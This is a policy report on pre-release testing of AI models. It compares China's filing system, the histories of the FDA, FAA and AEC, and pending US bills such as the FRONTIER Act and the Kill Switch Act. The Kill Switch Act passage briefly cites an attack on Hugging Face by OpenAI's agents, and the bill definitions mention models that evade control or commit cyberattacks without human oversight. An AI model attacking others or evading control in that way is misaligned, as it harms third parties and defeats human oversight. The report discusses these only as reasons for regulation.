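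A November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report does not represent any government's position, but the CAC could adopt this recommendation more easily than most regulators because it could add the tests to its existing filing procedure.

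### What outsiders can see and contest

China publishes the pass marks for its tests, while the United States has not done so for its classified cyber benchmark. A developer can run the Chinese standard's tests itself and get a fair idea of whether its model will pass. The CAC also regularly publishes a list of the services that have completed their filings.

The notices do not include test scores, refusals or the reasons for them, so outsiders cannot tell how many applications fail, how long reviews take, or whether officials apply the standard equally to large and small companies. There is also no public record of developers that withdraw after an informal warning.

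It is also doubtful whether a developer can effectively challenge a refusal. The Interim Measures provide no appeal process. People can contest some administrative decisions under general Chinese law, but it is unclear how this would apply when the CAC declines to accept a filing. A company that needs the same officials' approval for its next product also has little reason to sue them. Chinese courts are becoming more involved in AI policy, and the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion on when providers are liable for harm, which Yablonskaya (2026) analyses in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The opinion does not provide a way to review the regulator's decisions.

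The CAC is both a government regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. Its superiors in the Party can correct it, and other ministries share responsibility for supervising AI services. But these checks come from within the state, and the public has no way to ask why officials accepted one model and held back another. Carvao (2026) argues in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that testing before release becomes risky without statutory limits, clear standards, appeal rights, timelines and protection from political interference. China's system has fairly clear standards, but it is weak on appeals and was never meant to be free of political control.

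### A binding gate and a fast-moving industry

Chinese developers have worked under a mandatory pre-release test for three years, and their best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed American models. This counts against the claim that any such test would cripple AI development. Phoenix cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that put Chinese open models at 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads, ahead of American ones at 15.8 percent. President Xi Jinping reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in July 2026 while calling for new laws and risk monitoring. Trivium China, a consultancy, took this as a sign that Beijing ranks stability above short-term gains and is willing to slow some releases.

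China publishes successful filings but not refusals, so the growing list does not show how many products the system delayed or discouraged. The Measures regulate services to the public in China, and publishing a model's weights for anyone to download may not count as such a service. Part of the success of Chinese open models abroad may therefore have little to do with the filing system.

Critics object that the system tests for the wrong things. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central to its idea of AI safety, and that parts of this idea are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The list of risks supports the objection, since its first group includes subversion and harm to the national image, while biological weapons are not named anywhere. Some of the other categories, such as privacy, discrimination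 and false medical information, would be familiar to a European regulator, but a model can pass in all 31 categories and still be able to break into a hospital's network.

The filing system would be a good starting point for such tests because it already imposes a legal duty, lets officials refuse a launch, and uses a standard they can revise. It would need different testers, since someone who can recognise a forbidden answer may not know how to build a simulated network or judge advice about a virus. The tests would also take much longer, because a developer can grade a few thousand answers fairly quickly, while an uplift study may need hundreds of participants. Chinese developers have coped well with a quick and predictable test, but they have not yet had to wait for a slower one of this kind.

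## Drugs, aircraft and nuclear power: how older regulators joined testing to legal power

China requires many public AI services to pass a safety assessment before launch, and the United States has long required something similar of drug makers. The median approval time for a standard new drug application is now 12 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs this system, began with very few staff and little power over drugs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dealt with its staff shortage by letting manufacturers' employees certify much of an aircraft on its behalf. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had plenty of experts but was required to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it.

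### The FDA: making companies prove their case

The government could test drugs long before it could keep them off the market. In 1902 the Agriculture Department announced a Drug Laboratory, which one chemist initially ran alone. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) explains that under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, companies did not have to submit anything before selling a medicine. To remove one, officials had to prove that its label was false, and from 1912 they also had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. They once prosecuted a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes. The jury saw death certificates of diabetics who had taken it but still found for him.

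In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze, killed 107 people. The deaths led to the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made manufacturers show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But according to an FDA history of drug law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, so a drug could go on sale because officials had run out of time to review it.

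The FDA had too few people for this task. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the agency's history *Part III*. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who joined in August 1960, recalled in an interview for the FDA that about twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewed them. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) lists seven full-time and four part-time reviewers.

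One of Kelsey's first applications was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many countries. The drug could have gone through if she had missed the 60-day deadline. When the deadline came, she asked the company for better evidence, and she kept refusing approval despite heavy pressure. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The company had distributed it to nearly 20,000 Americans without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency later identified 17 American cases.

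Congress responded with the 1962 amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled studies", and could not sell it until the FDA had actively approved it.

The amendments also required the FDA to check whether about 4,000 drugs that it had cleared on safety alone since 1938 actually worked. It had too few staff to do this, so it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up thirty panels of six experts and finished its review in three years. Only the FDA could force a drug off the market, and acting on the panels' results took it much longer because companies demanded hearings and went to court. By 1984 it had completed 98 percent of the work and found about a third of the drugs ineffective.

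### What the industry's fees bought

After 1962 the FDA had the authority it needed, but many people thought its reviews took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 funded more reviewers by charging companies a fee for most applications and annual fees for factories and products. In return, the FDA committed to targets for review times. It could collect the fees only if it kept spending at least as much of its ordinary budget on drug reviews as before, adjusted for inflation, so the fees had to add to public funding.

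GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, measured the change:

| | 1993 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for drug and biological reviews (full-time equivalent) | About 1,300 | About 2,300 |
| Share of review spending paid by fees | 7% | Nearly 50% |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months | 14 months |

Researchers disagree about why reviews became faster. Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and a colleague (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money seemed to matter much more than its source. The effect must weaken as an agency grows, because 1,000 more staff would otherwise have cut 33 months from a 27-month process. The economist Mary Olson found in 2004 that the fee system shortened reviews by 34 percent even after accounting for the extra resources.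 If Carpenter and colleagues are right, a legislature could get the same speed by paying for reviewers out of taxes. Olson's result suggests that the targets and the reliance on fees also changed how the agency worked.

It is harder to establish whether the fees made the FDA too lenient. GAO found that the share of newly approved drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 1.56 percent for 1993 to 1996 to 5.34 percent for 1997 to 2000. The FDA reasonably objected that the numbers were too small to support a comparison. The percentages match 2 withdrawals among 128 drugs and 7 among 131, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Between the eight years before the law and the eight years after it, the rate rose only from 3.10 to 3.47 percent.

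There is better evidence that deadlines did some harm. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2012 study which found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market later. Officials with a 30-day limit for reviewing an AI model could face the same pressure.

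Forrest and colleagues found only fifteen studies of how factors other than clinical evidence influence FDA approvals, and two research programmes produced more than half of them. The studies of fees mostly measured speed, so they cannot show whether the FDA approved drugs that it should have rejected. No study tested whether the movement of staff between the agency and industry affected approvals. The evidence therefore neither establishes bias nor rules it out.

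Standards of evidence have also changed since the fees began. According to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, 80.6 percent of new approvals in 1995 to 1997 rested on at least two pivotal trials, the main studies of whether a drug works. In 2015 to 2017, 52.8 percent did. The fees may have contributed, but Congress and the FDA also created programmes for faster approval over the same period.

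The fees caused clearer problems inside the agency. GAO reported that food safety and medical devices received a smaller share of the FDA's budget, and that drug reviewers had more work and less training. Until 2002, the FDA also could not spend fee money on some monitoring of drugs after approval. An AI testing body that could spend its fees only on tests before release would have the same weakness.

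Companies can also renegotiate every five years, because the FDA works out its targets with industry and other groups before each renewal of the fee law. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that negotiators have agreed on terms for 2028 to 2032. The FDA has a strong reason to reach a deal because it would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers if Congress let the law lapse.

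### The FAA: manufacturers' employees as certifiers

In aviation, legal authority came before the capacity to inspect. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required aircraft to have federal certificates when the government had few engineers to inspect them. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later, the Federal Aviation Act created the FAA, which combined safety oversight and enforcement, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes.

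The FAA still has too few engineers to check every part of a modern airliner. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that doing all certification in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The agency instead delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer, in roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply, and the manufacturer writes plans for showing that its design meets them.
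2. The FAA decides which plans its own engineers will handle and which it will delegate.
3. The manufacturer tests and analyses the design.
4. For delegated work, authorised employees of the manufacturer decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies.
5. The FAA issues the certificate.

Delegation gives the government access to people who know the aircraft very well, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. Until 2009, the FAA appointed its delegates at Boeing individually, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Under a new system, Boeing chose the delegates, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

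The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail's horizontal surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans.

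Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

House investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator in 2012, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure.

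Delegation was only part of the problem. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots needed. The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had the legal power to ground the aircraft, but it reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

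Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For large airliners, it made several changes:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf.
- Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees or stop them from talking to the FAA.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without a command from the pilot.
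- The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The act kept delegation in place. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the act reported that Boeing's reforms had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees but had not eliminated them. The FAA had taken back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

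The EU's AI Office also relies heavily on developers' tests of their own models. Its position is weaker than the FAA's in one way, because the developers' testers do not act on its behalf. Some AI proposals favour licensed private testers, who would work outside the developer but could face similar pressure if the developer chose and paid them.

### The AEC: promoting and regulating one technology

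The US government had technical capacity in nuclear power before there was a private industry to regulate. In 1947 the AEC took over the wartime bomb programme, along with its laboratories and many of the country's best nuclear scientists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to license it.

In 1956 the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety said there was too little evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commissioners approved construction anyway and did not publish the committee's report. Congress responded the next year by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to make its reports on reactor applications public. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though without a major release of radiation.

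The promotional side of the AEC also controlled much of the safety research. Small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. Some of the agency's own experts expressed serious doubts at long public hearings that began in 1972. The AEC had excellent testers and the legal power to refuse a licence, but outsiders increasingly doubted that it would use that power against an industry it was supposed to promote.

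The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Public confidence in the AEC had fallen, and after the 1973 oil embargo the government wanted to combine its energy research in one agency. No single accident brought about the split. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, with its own research office. Another new agency, now part of the Department of Energy, took over reactor development and most of the laboratories.

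The split gave the regulator a single job and made one group of people accountable for it, but it did not immediately change how the regulator worked. Many NRC staff came from the AEC, and the agency still depended on the Energy Department's laboratories for much of its research. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC still had some of the AEC's old attitude of promoting nuclear power, and that it had concentrated too much on licensing new plants and too little on the safety of plants already running.

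The split also left the NRC open to political pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a specific reason. Having a separate agency makes such interference easier to see but cannot by itself prevent it.

Some AI testers also have a promotional role. The European Commission enforces the AI Act while trying to build a European AI industry. CAISI tests American models while defending American developers against foreign rules. CAISI cannot license anything, so its conflict of interest is milder than the AEC's was. The conflict would become much more serious if Congress gave CAISI power over releases without changing its other duties.

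### Where AI differs

Writers on AI often draw on these histories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in the nuclear field. The works on domestic safety rules are among the newest, and many treat the NRC and the FAA as possible models for AI regulation. Some want developers to show that the risks of their AI models stay below preset limits. Critics object that AI is software with countless uses, while nuclear weapons are physical and specific. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful if it shows which policies would fail. *Beyond Training* (2026), which studies how to govern AI models in use, draws on aviation, finance and drugs but treats none as a complete template.

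The biggest difference is that AI has no settled measure of safety. A drug company proves that a medicine works for a stated purpose, and the FDA weighs its benefits against its risks for patients. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its dangers often depend on what a hostile user does with it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than the outcome of a drug trial or the standard for a safe aircraft.

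Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can run a billion hours of test flights, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and from assumptions about pilots. Boeing's assessment of MCAS went wrong partly because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. AI testers cannot calculate risk in this way from the failure rates of a model's parts, and a few hundred failed attempts at an attack cannot rule out a success rate of one in a thousand.

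Even so, governments do not have to wait for a perfect test. Controlled trials were still developing when Congress required them in 1962, and an FDA official quoted by Meadows gives the law much of the credit for making them standard. Companies had little reason to pay for good trials while they could sell drugs without them. *Certified Safe* (2024), an early proposal for approving frontier models before release, recommends taking several preparatory steps before introducing the approval rule. That is a safer order than the FDA followed between 1938 and 1962, when a dozen or so reviewers worked against an automatic deadline. But developers may have little incentive to advance the science if legislators wait for it to mature.

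AI products also change much faster than drugs or aircraft. Drugs take about eight years to go from the first authorised clinical tests to approval, and the 737 MAX took five years to certify. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a 12-month review of the first would have ended months after the second replaced it. Developers would probably ask for a lighter review of each update. The 737 MAX shows the danger of granting this too easily. Boeing had it certified as a change to a 1960s design, and the fatal flaw was in one of the changes.

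If reviews before release cannot keep up, governments will have to learn more from what goes wrong afterwards. *Beyond Training* considers aviation the most useful example for this, because its regulators accept that some failures will happen and invest heavily in learning from each one. A government could require AI developers to report incidents without first settling how to measure a model's safety.

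Some AI models are much easier to recall than a drug or an aircraft, while others are impossible to recall. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users within hours in June 2026, whereas the FDA had to run a nationwide programme to recover supplies of thalidomide. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, or a closed model once someone has stolen and copied its weights. Hatz notes that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Because the FDA and the FAA can correct many mistakes after approval, they can tolerate more uncertainty in their decisions than an official who clears an open-weight model.

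Frontier AI also has very few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this makes the nuclear comparison more attractive, because governments can concentrate on five to ten large companies with expensive and visible computing centres. A small agency could get to know each company well, but each would have a lot of influence. If five developers paid equal fees to a testing body, each would provide a fifth of its fee income. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so a long grounding of its aircraft hurts airlines and suppliers across the country as well as the company. A government that relies on two or three AI developers for its own defence will similarly harm itself if it stops one of their models.

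## American legislation: a legal basis and a larger budget for public testing

No federal law requires AI developers to submit a model to government testers before release. Since September 2025, members of Congress have put forward five serious proposals on testing frontier models or stopping dangerous ones. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Money for public testing | What it compels | Who decides | Main check | Last recorded step |
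|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year for CAISI | Nothing | CAISI's director, on tests and publication only | Annual report to Congress; expires after five years | House committee approval, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million a year for CAISI, plus fees | Safety plans, reports on models and incidents, licensed auditors | CAISI, which cannot stop a release | Courts, when the government seeks a fine | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
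| FRONTIER Act | None | Similar duties, and obedience to emergency orders | Commerce secretary | Time limits, a hearing, notice to Congress, later court review | Referred to House committees, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None announced | A working means of shutting a model down | Homeland Security secretary | Consultation with two other officials | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A new Energy Department programme | Evaluation before release | Energy Department | General law on agency decisions | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 |

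### What officials can do without a new law

The executive branch can already sign voluntary agreements, test any model it can download or buy, and publish the results. It needs Congress to provide money and to impose a general duty on developers to hand over a model or wait for a test result.

Officials have used older laws to fill part of the gap. Biden collected developers' test reports under the Defense Production Act, and Trump's Commerce Department probably relied on export-control law when it restricted Anthropic's models. Congress wrote neither law for AI testing, so a permanent approval system based on them would be open to legal challenge. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Under *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading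 of an unclear statute.

### The CAISI bill and its $20 million ceiling

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The bill would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it within NIST. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts on salaries as high as the vice president's. The centre's director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These powers might have given CAISI's testers more say in the June 2026 decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI.

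Developers' cooperation would remain voluntary, and the bill expressly denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority. One clause would further separate testing from regulation by barring federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information that the developer gave the centre. The centre could make such information public only with the developer's consent.

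Like the similar rule proposed for Germany's institute, this one would probably make companies more candid but might prevent officials from acting on what the testers found. If CAISI's tests showed that an unreleased model was dangerous, the developer could argue that Commerce may not use those results to restrict it. The bill also lets the director publish evaluations, but it is unclear whether a developer could block a report on its own model. Reports on Chinese open-weight models would not raise this problem, so the law could entrench CAISI's current practice of publishing far more about Chinese models than American ones.

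The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research on how to interpret models, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research.

The authorising committee did not raise CAISI's budget, although many of its members seemed to want to. Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation act permits spending up to a stated amount, and an appropriations act provides the money, which may be less. Transformer reports that a House rule stops a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling was $20 million, so the authorising committee could not approve more than that.

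According to Transformer, the rule stopped amendments before members could formally introduce them, but the committee's record lists a $100 million amendment from Obernolte as withdrawn, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes him offering it. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but conceded that nobody yet knew the right figure. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts.

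The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). A bigger budget therefore faces little open opposition.

### What a larger centre would cost

The most detailed public cost estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo written when CAISI's budget was already $10 million. It proposes a "CAISI+" that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

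The annual budget would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff, among other costs. The staff would test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, research ways to control AI systems, and assess emergencies for the president. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

Much of the set-up cost would go on a secure computing facility. Some tests require a model's weights, so the government has to run the model on its own machines, where a foreign intelligence service might try to steal it. Other tests use secret data, for example on nuclear weapons. The memo recommends a core facility with no outside network connection, able to resist attacks by other states. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's computers. The core facility could be fairly small. The memo cites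 an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 for training one of Meta's models in 2024. The facility would take a long time to build, and without it CAISI could not safely hold the most valuable models' weights.

If CAISI+ ran at full cost from the start, its first three years would cost $356 million for the smaller version and $740 million for the larger. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $60 million over three years, about a sixth of the lower figure. The Great American AI Act would authorise $300 million plus fees. That might cover the smaller version, because the centre would take more than 18 months to reach full size and would cost less until then.

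The memo also proposes more outside scrutiny of CAISI than any of the five bills does. Congress's auditors would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would examine the quality of its science. The memo is more cautious about legal powers, recommending that the White House study existing law before telling Congress what is missing. Examples include guaranteed access to models or a power, like the National Transportation Safety Board's, to subpoena evidence after an incident.

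### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports their argument that lasting AI law needs support from both parties. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the centre could charge large developers fees in addition to its $100 million a year.

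Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire a licensed auditor. They would have to report on each new frontier model by the time they released it, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day, and the draft would protect employees who report violations. CAISI would have more money and information but would still have no power to delay a model's release.

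The sponsors never introduced the draft as a single bill. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer says this provision was too broad for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances. Some conservatives disliked it too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal pre-emption of state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

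### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps many of the draft's duties and adds a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

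The procedure has several stages:

1. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, must share the information behind the order, and has to show that adequate evidence supports it.
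3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. The secretary must publish final orders. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could carry up to ten years in prison.

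These rules would have improved on Commerce's treatment of Anthropic in June. The company would have known the conditions for lifting the restrictions on its models, and Commerce would have needed to show a danger on the scale the bill defines. But the restrictions lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period. Commerce would not have had to publish that order, and no court could have reviewed its factual basis unless a final order followed. While the order was provisional, the company could have asked a court only to rule the law itself unconstitutional.

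The connection to testing is also weak. The commerce secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the Commerce Department has published relevant methods. The bill authorises no money to develop such methods. It creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary must consult but can overrule.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out using export controls for this purpose. The clause might also cover requests like the one to OpenAI, since it applies to actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release. An official could still give another reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and a court would then have to decide what the real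 reason was.

Another weakness is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation assessed the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

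### The Kill Switch Act and mandatory evaluation

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). They cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the government's awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents, and to preserve the records. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the Homeland Security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the maximum fine for defying a shutdown order at $20 million a day.

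A duty to maintain an off switch is useful whether or not anyone has tested the model, but it helps little with open-weight models, which nobody can recall once released. The bill could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, whose exclusivity clause would block Homeland Security's power unless Congress expressly linked the two laws.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, goes furthest. The Energy Department would evaluate advanced systems, and developers could not release a system until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and breaking the rules would cost at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's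 *S. 2938* (2025).

The Energy Department is a plausible tester because it has supercomputers, nuclear weapons experts and long experience of secret work. But 90 days is very short when even CAISI's testing methods are still unsettled. The FDA's history suggests the risk of requiring approval before there are enough reviewers, although here a shortage could delay models instead of letting them through. The department also has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, so it would be judging some of its own partners.

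### Constitutional limits on approval before release

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether this protection also covers a model's weights, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code, or a service that runs on a company's servers.

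The government would argue that it was regulating what a model can do, much as it regulates machines. That argument is stronger for a test of whether a model can break into a computer network than for a test of the opinions it expresses. American courts would almost certainly strike down a version of China's filing standard, which grades answers about politics.

If releasing a model does count as speech, the Supreme Court's film censorship ruling in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a useful guide. It requires a censor to act within a short fixed period and prove its case, and a court to rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the government, but its delay before court review could be a problem. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would face a harder challenge because it would stop every covered release by default, including those nobody has reason to think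 dangerous.

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which usually means notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable. Officials can act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow the same pattern.

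Under ordinary administrative law, a judge can also overturn a decision that ignores important evidence or lacks a reasoned explanation. An agency with a published method and a documented test result could defend its decision much more easily. Judges expect officials to explain how the test result led to the restriction, but they do not need the test to be perfect.

### State disclosure laws and the attempt to override them

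California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new frontier models, and tell the state's emergency services office about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

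Neither law requires a developer to give the state a model to test or creates a laboratory that could test one. State officials can check whether a company published its plan and can penalise false statements, but they must rely on outside experts or the company itself to judge whether the company's tests were any good. An Illinois measure goes further by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, but the auditors would be private.

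Developers complain that they will have to follow a different set of rules in every state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

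The two Obernolte-Trahan measures differ in scope and duration. The Great American AI Act would override state laws aimed specifically at how companies develop models for a period of three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that states could still regulate how people use AI, but critics think the development stage matters most for safety. The FRONTIER Act covers less but has no end date. It would bar "new substantive obligations" on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, but it does not make clear whether laws already in force count as new.

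The FRONTIER Act would take away much of the states' own power. In return, their attorneys general could choose to receive auditors' reports and sue for fines. That could be a good exchange if the federal government were able to check what developers say, but the act alone would give federal testers no more money.

### The case against new powers

Many opponents fear that an emergency power would become a permanent licensing system. The FDA's history gives them some support, since Congress turned the agency's power to object to a new drug into a full approval requirement in 1962. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but seldom notices when they delay a useful one. Large companies can afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than their smaller competitors. The FRONTIER Act allows unlimited renewals, which makes the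 fear of a permanent system reasonable, although each renewal needs new findings and the developer can challenge it in court.

The opponents' position has been weaker since June 2026, because officials have shown they can restrict a model without a new law, a published test or an ordinary hearing. A statute with narrow grounds and real court review could leave the government with less power than it now claims. A cap on the number of renewals, or an expiry date for the power itself, would address much of the remaining objection.

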